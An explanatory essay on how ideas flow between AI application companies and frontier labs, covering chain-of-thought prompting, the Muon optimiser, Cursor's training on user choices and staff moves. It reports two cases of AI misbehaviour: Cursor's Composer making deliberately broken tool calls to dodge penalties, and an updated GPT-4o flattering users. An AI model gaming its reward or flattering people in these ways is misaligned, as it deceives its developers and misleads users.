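In December 2019, a Utah start-up called Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, a more powerful model, the following summer, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. Players could then experiment with GPT-3 through the game.

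In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern Branwen dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020 and credits AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's programming interface (API). GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication when it had to answer immediately, but it could succeed if the user set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

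A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so when it answers immediately, it does so without writing down intermediate results. Writing out steps lets it do more calculation and refer back to earlier results. It also breaks the problem into easier parts, which matters because errors compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time reaches the correct answer 59% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

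Zachary Robertson's forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes one of the early experiments. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. One copy of the game picked out the next number while another kept a running total. GPT-3 still made mistakes with large sums, and a commenter who tried a similar prompt got a muddled answer.

Gwern helped publicise the discovery, so he isn't a neutral source, but an early paper supports his account. Reynolds and McDonell wrote in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that successful prompting techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media among users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's API. They cited Robertson's experiment and similar ones by a Twitter user.

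Google researchers came to the idea with a different goal, which was to make a Transformer spend more computing on harder problems. Earlier researchers had tried to do this by redesigning the network. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) instead had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. With a few examples in the prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% without the scratchpad.

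*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) made the technique famous in January 2022 by showing that a model needed only about eight worked examples in its prompt to use it. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer. Neither helped much, so the model needed to write out the actual steps before answering.

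The idea certainly reached frontier models. Gwern reports that by 2023 developers routinely trained on written-out reasoning, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, four years after the players' discovery. It's much less clear that the idea came from the players. Wei and colleagues credit research from 2017 and 2021 in which models learned to write out their steps. They also cite Reynolds and McDonell, but for a different point, about how much results depend on the choice of examples. Google's researchers could therefore have found the players' experiments, though the published evidence suggests the idea came from academic research.

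The players were about a year and a half ahead of Nye and colleagues, so labs could have gained roughly that much time at most by paying attention to the players. The gain would probably have been smaller, because Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, and very few models were that large in 2020. Some of the delay may have come from waiting for better models rather than from not knowing the technique.

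Latitude's game gave thousands of curious people access to a powerful model, and some of them used it for purposes other than adventures. Latitude didn't invent the technique, but an application company can contribute to research this way without employing any researchers.

### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, is the clearest case of an outside technique reaching very large models. No application company developed it.

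Adam, the standard rule for adjusting a model's parameters over the past decade, treats them as a long list. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) explains that Muon keeps them in their natural form, as matrices (grids of numbers). An adjustment to a matrix combines many directions, and with Adam a few of them usually dominate. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, so the model also learns from patterns that would otherwise have little effect on it.

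Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial several times. A simple version is:

f(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

Here x is the strength of one direction, scaled so that no direction's strength is greater than 1. Over five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00. A strength of 0.5 reaches 1.00 after two rounds. Chips do this kind of multiplication very efficiently, and Muon typically adds less than 1% to the operations in a training run.

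The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, developed Muon with several collaborators. In October 2024, replacing AdamW (the usual version of Adam) with Muon made the record run 1.35 times as fast. The Simons Foundation reports that the record has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.23 in total, but that 37-fold gain comes from many other changes too. Researchers had often claimed to beat Adam after comparing a new optimiser with a badly tuned old one. The contest was a better test, because anyone who could get the same results from AdamW could have taken the record by switching back.

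Muon reached large models quickly. The Chinese lab Moonshot adapted it in early 2025 and trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025). In July 2025, nine months after the speedrun record, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. DeepSeek followed in 2026. It used Muon for most parts of its model because the model learned faster and trained more stably with it, but kept AdamW for a few parts such as the input and output layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

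These models are strong but trail the best closed ones, so they show that Muon helped labs behind the frontier. The evidence for frontier labs is indirect. Noah Amsel, who worked on Polar Express, a better set of polynomials for Muon, told the Simons Foundation that Microsoft Research and developers of larger "frontier-scale" models use it, but he didn't name the models. Jordan, who invented Muon, now works at OpenAI, which would make it easy for OpenAI to use Muon but doesn't prove that it does.

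Researchers also disagree about how much compute Muon saves at scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. But *Muon*, a set of notes on the optimiser, summarises a 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues in which the gain shrank as models grew, from 1.3- to 1.4-fold for models of up to 520 million parameters to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. They projected that the gain would vanish at 7 billion, and thought earlier comparisons had used poor settings for AdamW.

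DeepSeek's choice is evidence against that projection, because a lab has good reason to test its optimiser before an expensive run. Muon may also need changes at scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* measured models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that in some late layers, the weaker directions fade almost in proportion to model size. In a model 100 times larger, they would be about 80 times weaker, and the original polynomial could not correct them in the usual number of rounds. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate sequence of ten polynomials.

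Frontier labs might have found something similar without Jordan. Google researchers had published a closely related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018, and a lab could have developed its own version in secret. Muon's contribution to the frontier could therefore range from almost nothing to a one-time factor of about two.

### Did application companies invent anything the labs needed?

A good example is Character.AI, a chatbot company that had to make inference very cheap because it served a huge number of conversations to users who mostly paid nothing. In June 2024, the company described how it had made its key-value cache, the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens, more than 20 times smaller without hurting quality. It did so partly by limiting most layers to recent text and by sharing stored numbers between layers.

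Two months later, Google hired the company's founders, so the knowledge certainly reached a frontier lab. But one of those founders, Noam Shazeer, had invented one of the main techniques, multi-query attention, at Google in 2019. Google also had other experts on the subject and would probably have managed without Character.AI.

More recent cases are hard to find. In July 2025, the software developer Geoffrey Huntley described running a coding agent in an endless loop. On each pass, the agent gets the same instructions, has no memory of earlier passes, and continues from the files they left. By the end of the year, Anthropic offered a version as an add-on for Claude Code. The technique moved quickly from a user to a lab, but it went into a product, and there is no public sign that it changed how Anthropic trains Claude. It was also simple enough that someone at Anthropic could have thought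 of it. Like other scaffold techniques, it would matter to the frontier mainly if labs trained it into their models.

The strongest candidate from an application company is Cursor's method of training a model continuously on its users' choices.

### How a product trains a model

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on typing. In September 2025, Cursor explained how it uses these choices for reinforcement learning:

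1. It gives users the latest version of the model.
2. It records which suggestions they accept and which they ignore.
3. It rewards the model for accepted suggestions and penalises it for rejected ones.
4. It updates the model, releases the new version and starts again. Releasing a version and collecting enough data took one and a half to two hours.

The rewards also have to teach the model when to stay silent. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

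0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. For example, if users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79. Programmers saw fewer useless suggestions, which improved the product, but this is only weak evidence that the model could write better code.

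In March 2026, Cursor described applying the same approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. The signals included whether the model's edits stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent an annoyed reply. In a live test, edits survived about 2% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%. The model also learned to exploit loopholes. For example, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

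Cursor's gains are small, and Composer isn't a frontier model. The method's main advantage is that it uses real tasks, which companies that sell RL environments have to imitate. Its main drawback is that users' reactions are a weak signal, since someone may accept code with a hidden bug or reject a good suggestion because they had another plan.

OpenAI had a more serious problem with this kind of signal in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that tests with a small group of users had looked good. The ratings had reached a leading lab's main model, but they made it worse in a way those tests didn't reveal.

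Usage data has also helped. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, OpenAI took many of its training prompts from customers who had tried earlier models through its API. Paid workers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the customers' prompts and how much from the workers' answers and rankings. It also measures how well a model follows instructions, not whether it can solve harder problems.

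### What labs may learn from business customers

A frontier lab can generally train on data from its own consumer products. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic changed its policy in autumn 2025 and now asks users of its consumer plans whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. The setting is on by default, and if users agree, Anthropic can keep the data for up to five years.

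The rules for business customers' data are much stricter. Anthropic's commercial terms at the time of that change prohibited training on customers' content, and OpenAI by default trained on API data only if the customer opted in. Most application companies buy access to models under these terms. The most valuable usage data also usually does not pass through the API. When a programmer rejects a suggestion in Cursor, Cursor records the choice, but the lab that supplied the model may never see it.

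A lab therefore gets much less training data from an outside application than it would if it owned the application. Anthropic can learn from the Claude Code sessions that consumers agree to share, whereas data from Cursor's users mainly helps Cursor. An outside application could also reduce the lab's data by attracting programmers who would otherwise use the lab's own tool.

Labs can still learn something from business use. In September 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of the tasks that companies gave Claude through its API, using a system that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to staff. A lab can learn from such statistics that many customers are automating invoice processing, for example, but not what a good invoice workflow looks like, which is the part of the knowledge that is hard to transfer. To get that, a lab has to pay experts, work closely with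 a customer or hire people who have built the product.

### Who moves to the labs

In the two best-known moves of people from application companies, Google paid to license each company's technology and hired its founders and some of its researchers, without buying the company. The other cases in the table help show how often moves that look similar are of a different kind.

| Move | Date | Previous work | First role at the lab |
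|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's founders and about 30 staff to Google | August 2024 | chatbots, running on the company's own models | Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini |
| Windsurf's chief executive and some researchers to Google | July 2025 | an AI coding tool | coding agents at Google DeepMind |
| Three researchers from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | January 2026 | model research and training tools | positions under OpenAI's head of applications |
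| Peter Steinberger to OpenAI | February 2026 | OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant | personal agents |

Character.AI is the strongest evidence that people who move from application companies to frontier labs advance the frontier. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to press reports, in a deal that brought back the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who went straight to work on Google's main model. But Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer at Google and spent about two decades there before leaving in 2021. Without Character.AI, he might have stayed and worked on Google's language models. In that case, Google lost three years of his work because of Character.AI and gained only what he and his colleagues learned there.

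Windsurf fits von Hippel's theory better, because its founders had built a popular coding product and hadn't come from a frontier lab. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring them. If knowledge of what programmers need is hard to convey in writing, hiring the people who have it makes sense. The clearest public result came four months later, when Google released Antigravity, a coding product. The team may also have improved Gemini's coding ability, but Google already had many people working on that, and no published evidence separates the team's contribution from theirs.

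Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines. That company was itself a model developer, led by a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, so the hires are not a case of people moving from applications to a frontier lab. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* adds that Zoph would report to the head of applications, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, so if anything, OpenAI was moving research talent towards its products.

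By Greenblatt's formula, adding 30 average researchers to a lab with 3,000 would speed up its software progress by at most about 0.5%. Deals worth billions therefore make sense as a way to speed up research only if the people they bring in are far better than average or know something the lab can't easily learn.

### Who leaves

Researchers also leave frontier labs to start application companies. Aravind Srinivas worked at OpenAI before co-founding the search company Perplexity, and Gabriel Pereyra worked at Google DeepMind before co-founding Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Character.AI also began this way. Neowin notes that OpenAI had mostly been losing prominent staff in the year before Zoph returned.

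Some moves reverse quickly. In July 2025, two leaders of Claude Code left Anthropic for the company behind Cursor and returned about two weeks later. A count of departures and hires would include four moves, even though they had almost no effect on either company.

The best public data on careers covers moves between labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. These figures suggest that labs compete for staff mainly with each other, but they don't show how many new hires came from application companies.

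It isn't clear whether application companies supply more talent to frontier research than they take from it. They can train engineers who later join a lab, and the chance of starting a company may attract people to AI. But a founder who leaves a lab usually takes scarce experience with them and may recruit former colleagues. The known cases suggest that when the most senior researchers leave for application companies, the labs either lose them or later get them back.

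### The flow from labs to applications

The flow from labs to applications is far larger and much better documented. Application companies build on labs' models, follow their published advice on prompting and adopt their tool formats. AI Dungeon could reveal what GPT-3 was able to do only because OpenAI had supplied the model. Even Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, started from a lab's open-weight model.

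Incentives partly explain why influence from labs to applications is better documented than influence in the other direction. An application company often advertises which model it uses, and its contracts and bills leave a record. A frontier lab gains nothing by announcing that it copied an idea from a customer. Labs also publish much less about training than they did in 2022, when Wei and colleagues listed their influences in a paper. If OpenAI had adopted Cursor's training loop in late 2025, outsiders would probably not know.

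Successful transfers are more frequent than they look because some are kept secret, but that doesn't mean they are common. A hidden transfer would also count only if the lab wouldn't soon have found the idea itself. Labs have their own consumer products and coding tools, and hundreds of researchers looking for improvements, so an application company's lead on any one technique is likely to be short. The companies most likely to have a larger effect are those that train models on work the labs can't see, in fields where good judgement is hard to write down.
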